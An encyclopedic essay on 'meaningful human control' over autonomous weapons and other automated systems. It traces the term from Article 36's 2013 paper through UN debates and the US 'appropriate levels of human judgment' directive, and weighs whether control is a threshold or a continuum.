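# Meaningful human control: a threshold in the autonomous weapons debate, a continuum in generative art and elsewhere

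## What a threshold and a continuum of human control are

Meaningful human control (MHC) is substantial, rather than nominal, human control over an automated system. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 brought it to prominence from 2013. Writers have since applied it to automated driving, care robots and software that supports people's decisions, according to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024). People disagree about what makes control substantial, and about whether MHC is a threshold or a continuum. On the threshold reading, a system either has enough human control to count as meaningful or it does not. On the continuum reading, held by the artist Memo Akten among others, MHC comes in degrees and needs no cut-off.

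States have argued over autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. In November 2026 they gave themselves two years to draw up an instrument on these weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A treaty needs some kind of threshold to forbid a weapon for having too little human control; if control is only a continuum, the treaty can only urge states towards more of it. For designers of cars, clinical software or artistic tools, a threshold makes control a test to pass before release, while a continuum makes it a quantity to weigh against speed, accuracy and convenience for as long as people use the system.

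### Autonomous weapons and their critical functions

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, describes how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After activation, sensors measure signals such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radar reflections. The system compares these measurements with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not choose the particular object it hits, and probably does not know exactly when or where it will strike.

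A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A pressure mine's sensor responds to weight, and its target profile is roughly anything heavy enough to set it off. But many advanced weapons fall outside the definition. Anews, in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), gives the example of a remotely operated drone whose operator makes all the decisions about targets and force.

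Whether a weapon is autonomous in this sense depends only on its critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. A drone that plots its own route has autonomy in navigation, and a missile that stays locked on a target a person picked has autonomy in tracking, but the ICRC does not count either as an autonomous weapon for that reason alone. Its definition also excludes decision support systems, computer tools that help people decide, for instance by proposing targets.

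The United States, whose wording other states have often borrowed, defines the term in almost the same way. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the American directives of 2012 and 2023 and found one small change. The newer text drops the word "human" before "operator", then defines an operator as a person. Despite the similar definitions, people still use the term inconsistently. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and security website Just Security, complains that people routinely conflate autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

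### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves each action, as with the operator of a remotely controlled drone. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself and the person can only veto what it does, as with the crew supervising a ship's close-in defence gun, which fires at incoming missiles unless someone stops it. A person is out of the loop if they have no part in the process after activation, as with someone who lays a mine and walks away.

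A weapon with a person on the loop is still autonomous, because it selects and engages targets without needing anyone's approval. The 2012 US definition, quoted in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, expressly included weapons that their operators can override. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all present-day autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. An autonomous weapon can therefore be under human control, so sorting weapons into autonomous and non-autonomous ones does not settle the debate about human control.

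A person who is out of the loop can still have influenced what the system does. Before activation, a commander can restrict the types of target, the area and the hours of operation. The ICRC expects commanders to assess the lawfulness of every possible strike at that point, since they will have no later chance to do so. The loop terms leave out these earlier decisions because they describe only a person's position while the system runs.

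### Levels of automation

Engineers graded the division of labour between people and machines long before anyone spoke of meaningful human control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles, especially their sensors and manipulator arms. This work could not be fully automated because many underwater tasks differ each time, but a computer could take over parts of it. Their report set out a scale of ten levels of automation.

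At level one the person makes every decision. At level two the computer lists options, at level three it narrows them down, and at level four it suggests one, which the person can ignore. At level five the computer carries out its chosen action if the person approves. At level six it gives the person a limited time to stop the action, and otherwise goes ahead. From level seven the computer acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at level seven, does so only on request at level eight, and at level nine does so only if its own criteria call for a report. At level ten the computer does the whole job and the person has no role.

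The loop vocabulary is a coarse version of this scale. A person is in the loop at level five, on the loop at level six, and out of the loop from level seven upwards.

The abstract of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a tradition of binary allocation, in which designers gave each task either to the human or to the machine. Interest in intermediate levels of automation grew out of the worry that operators with nothing to do lose track of the situation and perform badly when they have to step in.

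The ten levels also rest on the assumption that every gain in automation reduces the person's control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, loosened this assumption by asking which functions to automate as well as how far. They distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A weapon could then automate the gathering and analysis almost completely and leave the choice to a person, a combination that a single number describes badly. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

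The scale also doesn't specify which of the arrangements it ranks are acceptable, and this matters more for MHC than the number of dimensions. An engineer can place a system at level six without deciding whether that level is acceptable for an underwater arm, let alone a gun.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about meaningful human control tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether control comes in degrees, whether some minimum degree is required, and whether that minimum is the same everywhere.

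Whether human control comes in degrees is mostly a question of fact, and it very likely does. A person with more time, better information and a working stop button has more control than a person who lacks them. But if one system gives its operator longer to decide and another provides better explanations of its behavior, it may be impossible to say which operator has more control. Control can therefore come in degrees even if some systems can't be ranked against each other.

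People also disagree about what to count. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* spreads control over the designers who choose the training data, the commanders who set limits on a mission and the operators who watch it, and suggests that operators have in some ways the least control of all. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, from a site on military education, insists that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. (The Just Security article calls its stages a "continuum", but that is a continuum of moments in a weapon's life. It is a different thing from a continuum of more and less control, and the shared word invites confusion.)

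Measuring human control cannot settle whether a minimum should be required. Campaigners for a weapons treaty say it should. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) attributes to the ICRC, civil society groups and many governments the position that a treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and require such control for any it does not prohibit. This rule must divide weapons into two groups, even if human control varies by degree. States have since moved some way towards this position. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the UN expert group's September 2026 report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. States could agree on that and still disagree about how much control is enough.

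Only someone who accepts a minimum level of human control has to ask whether it is the same everywhere. Abbink and colleagues observe that different applications have different requirements for control, and the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" seems to allow for this too. A required minimum that rises or falls with the task, the target and the setting is a context-dependent threshold. Control requirements can depend on context and still involve a cut-off, because in any given setting a system is on one side of the limit or the other.

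Drink-driving law shows that a threshold and a continuum are compatible. Blood alcohol concentration varies smoothly, but the law sets a limit on it, and many countries set a lower limit for novices or bus drivers. For human control, let *c* be the amount of control that a person has over a system and *m* the minimum required. The continuum reading is about the value of *c*, while the threshold reading is about whether *c* ≥ *m*, or *c* ≥ *m*(*s*) if the minimum depends on the setting *s*. These inequalities would make little sense if control did not come in degrees. L’Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises the ICRC's view as a demand for a "minimum level of human control", which is a cut-off on a graded quantity.

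The two readings therefore conflict only over *m*. Someone can deny that such a value exists and hold that we can only discuss whether there is more or less control. Someone else can carefully measure and compare systems without ever saying how much control would be enough. A person who neither denies nor ignores *m* can hold that control is a continuum with a threshold on it.

### One operator and three time limits

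Suppose software analyses drone footage and proposes targets to an operator one at a time. The weapon strikes a target if the operator approves it, but not if the operator rejects it or does nothing. At first the operator has ten minutes to decide on each target, then one minute, then ten seconds. Everything else stays the same, including the software, the screen, the operator's training and the authority to refuse.

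With ten minutes, the operator can study the footage, check the location against a list of hospitals and schools, look for civilians nearby and call a colleague about a doubtful case. With one minute, the operator can look at the footage and perhaps make one of those checks. With ten seconds, the operator can read the software's label, glance at the image and press a button.

The table applies each way of describing control to the three stages. Its cut-offs are invented for illustration.

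| | Ten minutes | One minute | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets reviewed in an hour | 6 | 60 | 360 |
| Operator's place in the loop | In | In | In |
| Level of automation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Continuum reading | Most control | Less | Least |
| Threshold reading, cut-off at two minutes | Enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Context-dependent threshold: warship on the open sea, cut-off at thirty seconds | Enough | Enough | Not enough |
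| Context-dependent threshold: vehicle in a town, cut-off at five minutes | Enough | Not enough | Not enough |

Because a person approves every strike, the system's classification never changes under the loop vocabulary or the 1978 scale. The operator stays in the loop and the system stays at level five. Even at the ten-second stage, it is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. If MHC required only a person's approval, the system would pass at every stage. Article 36 rejected that standard early on, in its argument for the term. Abbink and colleagues quote its premise that someone who simply presses a "fire" button at a computer's prompting, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in a substantive sense.

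On the continuum reading, the operator's control falls steadily as the available time shrinks, so the operator has less at one minute than at ten, and less again at ten seconds. This would help a designer see which changes increase control, but it does not settle whether a commander should switch the system off. The continuum reading can also allow for a point at which the operator has no control, perhaps at two seconds, when nobody could take in the image. But that point is a fact about the operator, and the minimum control required could be well above zero.

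If the cut-off is two minutes, someone who holds the threshold reading can say definitely that the system was acceptable at first and stopped being acceptable at some point as the time fell to one minute. But this verdict leaves out differences in degree. One minute and ten seconds both count as "not enough", although the operator with one minute can still catch some errors. If the cut-off were thirty seconds, ten minutes and one minute would both pass, and the verdict would be the same despite the tenfold reduction in time.

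The verdicts in the two context-dependent rows differ only at one minute. A warship is a military target by its nature, but a vehicle in a town may be one only because of who is using it and for what. The operator has more to find out about the vehicle, so the minimum time required is longer.

The number of minutes an operator has is a proxy for control. Just Security lists automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), fatigue and overload among the limits on operators, and says that an interface that hides uncertainty makes intervention "more symbolic than substantive". Grounded Curiosity calls for systems that run at human speed and for users who understand the system and the place where they are using it. An operator with ten minutes but no way to see how uncertain the software's output is may have less control than one with three minutes and a well-designed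 interface. A rule that set only a number of minutes would rank the first operator as having more control.

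## How Article 36 introduced the term, 2013 to 2016

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots*, a short paper on British policy published in April 2013. It discussed a gap between what British ministers had promised about autonomous weapons and what the Ministry of Defence's doctrine allowed.

Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords on 26 March 2013 that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Earlier that month he had written that no planned offensive system would be able to attack without involving a human in the command decision. The ministry's 2011 doctrine note was more permissive. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step"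 to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data without human authorisation, and this would be "entirely legal" if the control system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, said that existing law was sufficient and that the government had no plans to call for a ban.

Lord Astor's promise and the doctrine note do not strictly contradict each other. If a person chooses the search area and the type of target, a minister can describe the aircraft's attack as under human control. Article 36 saw that someone sets the mission parameters for every autonomous weapon anyone envisages, so a promise of human control that this person could satisfy would rule out none of them. It used the word "meaningful" so that the requirement would exclude some.

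The organisation asked the government to commit itself to meaningful human control over individual attacks and explain what that involved, to strengthen its commitment not to develop weapons without such control, and to accept that a treaty was necessary. The treaty would contain a positive obligation to keep each attack under meaningful human control, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would follow from it. A ban on its own needs a definition of the forbidden machines, which is hard to write when they do not exist yet, whereas the obligation describes the human role. Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, later gave this as a reason for the approach in the background paper *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016).

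Article 36 listed three requirements in 2013 and said there might be more. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

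The paper also argued for a cut-off. Britain reviews the legality of new weapons but does not publish the reviews. If a weapon needs human involvement to pass, the reviewers must already have some idea of how much is enough. Otherwise, Article 36 argued, it is hard to see how they can review weapons effectively.

The government did not take up the proposal. At the UN Human Rights Council later in 2013, it again held that existing rules were sufficient. Thomas Nash, Article 36's director, called this position "meaningless and even disingenuous" in the group's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots*. By 2016 Britain had said that it would not develop lethal autonomous weapons, but Article 36 complained in *Human control and autonomous weapons* that the British concept of such weapons was narrow and futuristic, and that the government still had not explained what human control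 was.

### Earlier calls for human control

Opponents of autonomous weapons had been writing about human control for some years. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which four academics founded in 2009, expressed a similar idea without using the phrase. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) proposed discussing a prohibition on armed autonomous systems, on the ground that machines should not decide to kill people. In October 2010 a majority at an ICRAC workshop endorsed the Berlin Statement, which warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force and the conduct of war. It required at least one human being to be personally responsible and legally accountable for each decision to use force. It also acknowledged that a treaty would need "rigorous and specific definitions" and might make exceptions where automation had long been customary.

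Article 36's own call for a ban, *Ban autonomous armed robots* (March 2012), did not contain the phrase either. In it, Bolton, Nash and Moyes proposed a "red line" at fully autonomous targeting. They compared autonomous weapons with landmines, since both respond to a signal with force. They conceded that missile defence might need separate consideration.

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* describes as the first detailed case against autonomous weapons from a civil society organisation. Article 36's account of the report concerns machines making decisions on the use of force and does not mention meaningful human control. The same month the US Department of Defense issued a directive that used "human control" in one definition but mainly required "appropriate levels of human judgment".

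By April 2013, "human control" was already an established expression, and a British minister had just used it. Article 36 added "meaningful" before it and "over individual attacks" after it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the term. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the organisation with making human control central to a debate where the idea was already present.

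### A weapon, its critical functions or an attack

People soon began to use the phrase without saying what the human should control. UNIDIR noticed this in 2014 and listed three possibilities: the weapon system, its critical functions or each individual attack. It urged anyone who used the term to say which they meant.

Whether an army has meaningful human control can depend on whether a person must control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Suppose an army sends an armed aircraft over a district of 400 square kilometres for six hours to destroy any tank it detects. Engineers have tested the aircraft thoroughly, and its crew can call it back. If control over the weapon is enough, the army arguably has it. UNIDIR reports that some people think reliable and predictable design can provide sufficient control without anyone approving each strike. If a person must control the critical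 functions, the army does not have control, because the aircraft's sensors determine which tank is struck and when. If a person must control each attack, the answer depends on whether the six hours count as one attack or each strike on a tank counts separately.

UNIDIR divided military control into stages, including gathering intelligence, identifying a target, weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage and deciding to attack. It is unclear whether meaningful human control is equally necessary at each stage. UNIDIR also noted that a requirement would sometimes be hard to meet. An enemy may jam the link to a weapon, and in a conflict between equally advanced opponents, automated decisions may come too fast for people to follow. Autonomy is also most useful to an army in these situations, so a strict requirement would disadvantage it most there.

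### How one attack could cover many strikes

Article 36 chose the attack as the object of human control because IHL already attaches human duties to it. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify that the target is a military objective, choose suitable means, and call the attack off in certain circumstances. The objective must be specific and offer a military advantage at the time. Because the law addresses human beings, Moyes concluded that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgement. In his view, a weapon may follow a programme that resembles a legal rule, but it does not apply the law, however good the programme is.

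The law does not fix the size of an attack, however. One attack can include several strikes on several objects, and Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, observe that neither the distance between the objects nor the duration of the attack has a settled limit. Past practice has suggested some boundaries, but an autonomous weapon could exceed them by finding objects of one type across a whole region. A state could then call the whole deployment one attack and have a commander assess it once. The commander would formally have judged every attack while knowing very little about most of the places the weapon struck.

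Moyes gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are in a bounded area that the commander knows about, it may be reasonable to let a weapon strike them one by one after a single decision. The wider the area they are spread over, the less of it the commander understands. At some point the legal assessment stops being reasonable, but existing law does not define that point.

Moyes expected stretching the concept to reduce protection for civilians, since a commander can assess the risk to them more accurately for specific events in a small area over a short time. He also expected it to weaken the law, because a commander could approve a large operation on its overall expected results even though some of its strikes would be violations if judged separately. National weapons reviews could not prevent this, because the reviewers would be testing the weapon against a concept that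 the weapon itself was changing.

This part of the argument treats control as a matter of degree. Moyes claims that the amount of control *c* falls as the area or duration of independent operation grows, provided that the environments are equally complex. (A large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land.) He does not specify how many square kilometres or hours would make *c* too small.

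States have occasionally put such a number in a treaty. A 1907 Hague convention prohibits laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the layer losing control of them. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, cites this as a precedent. UNIDIR mentions the same convention but doubts whether time limits would work for autonomous weapons, since an army might set the system to reactivate automatically at the end of each period.

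A similar doubt applies to Article 36's proposal, because a state that can redefine an attack can also change what a duty of "control over individual attacks" covers. The demand for information is the main safeguard against this. A commander who must understand the place where force will fall cannot easily treat a whole region as one attack.

### The "fire" button and the elements of control

Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, worked out this content with Moyes for a CCW meeting of experts in April 2016. They started from the premises that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding what is going on, is not enough.

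The first premise rules out having no human control. The second rules out an arrangement in which a person takes part in every strike and could stop any of them by doing nothing. Together they imply a minimum above the control held by someone who presses the button without understanding the situation, but not how far above. Roff and Moyes offer the premises as a starting point that many states and campaigners already share, and do not derive them from anything more basic.

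They then set out the elements that increase human control, and Moyes repeated these elements in his own paper. The table compares them with the 2013 list.

| Element | Article 36, 2013 | Roff and Moyes, and Moyes, 2016 | Still open in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Not on the list | Predictable, reliable and transparent | How predictable it must be |
| Information | Target area, reasons for the proposed target, objectives, effects | The outcome sought, the technology and the context of use | How much knowledge of the area is enough |
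| Action | A positive human action starts the attack | Timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention | How quickly someone must be able to intervene |
| Accountability | Those who assess and carry out the attack | Also the wider system that produces the technology and the information | What the "certain standard" of accountability is |

A technology is predictable if it responds in expected ways. It is reliable if it seldom fails and its failures don't cause outcomes people want to avoid. It is transparent if the people who use it can understand how it works. But predictability depends on the setting as well as the machine. A sensor that recognises tanks in an empty desert may behave differently in a town full of lorries, so designers have to supply guidance and limits on where commanders may use the weapon.

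The user needs accurate information about the outcomes to seek and avoid, the technology, and its surroundings. For a weapon, this means knowing which objects its sensors will treat as targets and how it applies force. A heavy explosive with a wide blast requires more knowledge of the surroundings than a narrow projectile that does not fragment. Information also goes out of date as people move and the commander's intentions change, so the human action has to be timely, and a weapon that operates for a long time may need someone who can stop it.

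Roff and Moyes's account of intervention is less convincing. They say "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that for very fast systems another system or process could intervene instead of a human. No person could act within a picosecond, which is a trillionth of a second. An automatic safety cut-out may well make a weapon safer, but it is strange to count it as human control unless a person has at least decided when it should operate.

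Accountability depends on the other elements. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates only if those subordinates were under the commander's effective control. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that a commander without meaningful human control over a weapon would similarly escape liability in most cases, and that requiring such control would close this accountability gap. Roff had suggested another route to accountability for the near term, based on an analogy with the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. A commander who failed to train and care for such an animal properly could be guilty of dereliction of duty.

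Control in this sense covers design and training before a war, attacks during it and accountability afterwards. But Roff and Moyes insist that control at one stage does not make up for its absence at another. A general who approves a campaign does not, by doing so, control the individual attacks within it. Someone has to exercise legal judgement at the tactical level, where those attacks take place.

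### A threshold without a fixed place

Roff and Moyes say that people have mainly used the term meaningful human control "to describe a threshold". But among the issues for further negotiation, they list whether a "fundamental threshold" exists and whether anyone can assess which side of it a technology falls on. Moyes was firmer in his own paper the same month, writing that human control must be in some way substantial and that "we use the term 'meaningful' to express that threshold".

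The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. In both papers, some levels of control are too low. Roff and Moyes left open whether there is a single basic minimum that an assessor could apply to any technology. They expected policymakers to draw lines, since policy generally needs boundaries that simplify a complex reality, but they thought the position of those lines would be a political choice. Moyes likewise wrote that the elements contribute cumulatively to the "extent" of human control, and that each has a test of "sufficiency", which he did not specify. The 2016 papers thus describe a scale with a minimum and leave states to decide where that minimum lies.

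Campaigners used the phrase to define the weapons they wanted banned. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Article 36 helped to found, launched on 23 April 2013. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said at the time that "the line needs to be drawn now" (Human Rights Watch, 2013). In their memorandum of April 2016, Human Rights Watch and IHRC defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and called on states to ban them. Under that definition, requiring meaningful human control is equivalent to banning the weapons. The Campaign said so in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018), calling the two "two sides of the same coin", provided the control is "truly meaningful".

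Human Rights Watch and IHRC pointed to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as a model for such a line. It prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control after assessing the situation. This shows that states can base a prohibition on human control, but mines are an easier case than autonomous weapons. An inspector can tell a tripwire from a remote trigger, whereas two drones with identical buttons may differ only in how much their operators understand when they press them.

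### The complaint that "meaningful" is undefined

Diplomats quickly took up the phrase but soon had doubts about it. Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least nine states that referred to human control at the CCW's expert meeting in 2014, and at least 27 in 2015. At least 18 asked for further discussion of the concept. The Czech Republic supported meaningful human control over decisions to kill, but said the challenge was to establish precisely what it would entail. Japan warned that consensus would not be easy. UNIDIR called "meaningful" an inherently subjective word, because people give different meanings to the same facts.

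Moyes replied that the critics had missed the point of the word "meaningful", which was to mark where states still had to define the necessary control. Any substitute, such as "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary", would be just as vague until states defined that control, he argued. Roff and Moyes wrote that the particulars had been left open "so as to foster conversation and agreement". Moyes also suspected that some diplomats disliked the formula because it had not come from a state.

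He preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" ties the standard to the context, and because it suggests human meaning rather than an administrative procedure. His reasons seem to favour one standard for all settings. His remarks about land and sea are compatible with that, because they concern how much control a commander has in each environment, and the amount required could be the same in both.

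The reply deals well with the complaint about the adjective, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know whether it may buy a particular weapon. UNIDIR suggested that even a legal rule might not need a precise definition, since IHL treaties rely on terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach to control in 1986, when it considered whether the United States was legally responsible for the conduct of the contra rebels in Nicaragua, whose government accused it of financing, training and supplying them. The court held that responsibility would require "effective control" of the operations in question, and found that the United States did not have it. Human Rights Watch and IHRC note that the judges did not say what would have been enough.

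A legal threshold can therefore work without a stated position, at least when a court can look back at the facts. But designers and commanders need an answer before anyone uses the weapon. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) accepted that imprecision helps states reach consensus on a new technology, but argued that an "interpretive floor" should limit that imprecision. She also held that any interpretation of the requirement should be consistent with the existing rules on distinguishing civilians, proportionality and precautions, and should not weaken the protection they give.

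The complaint continued after the meetings that prompted it. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* finds the term confusing even in the 2013 paper, and argues that it has not yet produced a clear and enforceable standard. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" the Achilles' heel of the debate and proposes "mindful" instead, to emphasise deliberate, conscious judgement. "Mindful" does describe what the person at the "fire" button lacks, but Moyes's 2016 reply applies to it too, since negotiators would still have to decide how much deliberation a person needs before a strike.

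## The United States formula of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States adopted its formula in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons, five months before Article 36 published its paper. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its January 2023 replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this requirement almost word for word.

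The formula requires designers to leave room for human judgement. A separate clause requires those who authorise or operate a weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. The judgement can be a commander's before launch or an operator's during the attack. It concerns the use of force in general, whereas Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks. The 2023 glossary defines "fielding", "failure" and "operator", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

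### Why "judgment", and why "appropriate"

The directive doesn't explain why it uses "judgment" rather than "control", but the weapons it covers suggest a reason. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The 2023 text counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. After launch, the pilot no longer controls the missile in any ordinary sense but has already judged the target. Requiring judgment is therefore looser than requiring continuous control, which would rule this missile out. But it is stricter for someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, because that person controls whether the weapon fires without judging anything.

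The case for "appropriate" is that the right amount of judgement varies by weapon, domain and situation. A ship's crew under attack from several missiles at once cannot deliberate over each one, while staff officers planning a strike on a bridge may have days. Any single required level would be unattainable for the crew or far too lax for the planners.

Officials apply the formula through a review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. They verify that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment and that the weapon will finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get an operator's input.

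Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, so the definition matters. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, so an aircraft that searches a district for any tank is autonomous and needs senior approval. The distinction is clear, but it only determines who must approve a weapon and does not prohibit any weapons.

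The two versions differ in several details:

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles, if they do not select humans as targets | Those that fire only at equipment, now including defenders of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | Has no stated exception, but another clause still requires a legal review |

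An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the updated directive "a clarification, not a major change". Under both the old and new versions, senior officials review a weapon that selects human beings as targets and may approve it.

### Horowitz and Scharre's primer

The fullest American attempt to explain what the rival phrase, "meaningful human control", could require came from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote it, had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). His co-author, Michael Horowitz, was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania.

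Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from how people control existing weapons. They argue that states will not adopt a definition that outlaws weapons whose use is uncontroversial, some of which reduce civilian casualties, and that such a definition would also fail to identify what is new about autonomy. They apply this argument to the standards that ICRAC, the robot arms control group, proposed in May 2014, which called for the commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of suspending the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have attacked without full awareness since at least the catapult, and have never been able to suspend an attack after throwing a rock.

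They then describe current practice. A commander who sends a squad into a building may have time to think, but a soldier entering a room has a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds, and knows about the target only from sensors and computers. In a planned strike on a fixed target, lawyers, staff and commanders have already chosen the target, and the pilot only delivers the weapon. When a pilot supports ground troops, a controller among those troops may have the main responsibility.

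For contrast, they borrow a variant of the "fire" button case. Whenever a light bulb goes on, a person in a room must press a button that fires a weapon. The fighter pilot also acts on a machine's signal, but combines it with other knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the situation to judge whether to fire. The difference cannot be time, since the person in the room might have all day.

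From this comparison and from the advocates' own statements, Horowitz and Scharre derive three "essential components" of meaningful human control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the operators have had the training, so that control over its use is effective.

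Later authors cite the primer in support of the threshold reading. Its three components are jointly necessary, so a user who meets only two of them lacks meaningful control. The primer does not require a person to approve each target, recall a weapon after launch, know everything about the target area or deliberate for a set time. Nor does it require any one person to have all the information, because operators may rely on other people's decisions, provided each person remains answerable for their own part.

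Only the second component specifies how much is enough, and it does so by reference to the law. A lawful attack takes more information in some settings than in others, so the required amount varies while the legal test stays the same. The requirement is therefore a context-dependent threshold, *m*(*s*), whose value IHL fixes in each setting. The primer supports the threshold reading to that extent, but a designer could not determine the required level of control from it without first doing the legal analysis.

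If every accepted use of weapons counts as an example of meaningful control, the concept can never be used to show that an accepted use has too little of it. Horowitz and Scharre start from accepted uses largely because they want a definition that states will accept, but what states accept is poor evidence of how much control an attack needs.

The formula also leaves open the level at which someone must exercise control. Control could rest with the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders a particular attack, or the designers who make lawful use possible. This matters for the aircraft that hunts tanks over a whole district, because the person who sends it out may make an informed decision about the mission but not about any single tank.

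### Does human control restate the law or add to it?

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views of meaningful human control. In the first, it is a principle of weapon design and use that helps armies comply with the existing law of war and adds no new rule. In the second, which they call maximalist, it is a separate requirement, so a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal because it lacked human control.

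Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain if a weapon complied with the rules on distinction and proportionality, and they find three possibilities in the literature. If the weapon malfunctioned and struck the wrong people, perhaps no human would be accountable. Some decisions, such as weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, are moral judgements that people arguably ought to make even if a machine could make them lawfully. And a weapon that is legal when it works could strike many wrong targets when it fails. Horowitz and Scharre do not decide whether meaningful human control adds a requirement to existing law, and the components they propose for it support both answers. The test for information comes directly from existing law, but the requirement of a conscious decision could exclude a weapon that obeyed the law while its operator pressed a button when prompted by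 a light.

If states adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" and left it vague, Crootof's "interpretive floor" would prevent any reading of it from weakening the protection that IHL already gives civilians. For example, a government might argue that an attack was under meaningful human control because an officer had signed the order, and that the army therefore did not need to check the target. The floor would rule out that reading, because the duty to check exists whatever the phrase means.

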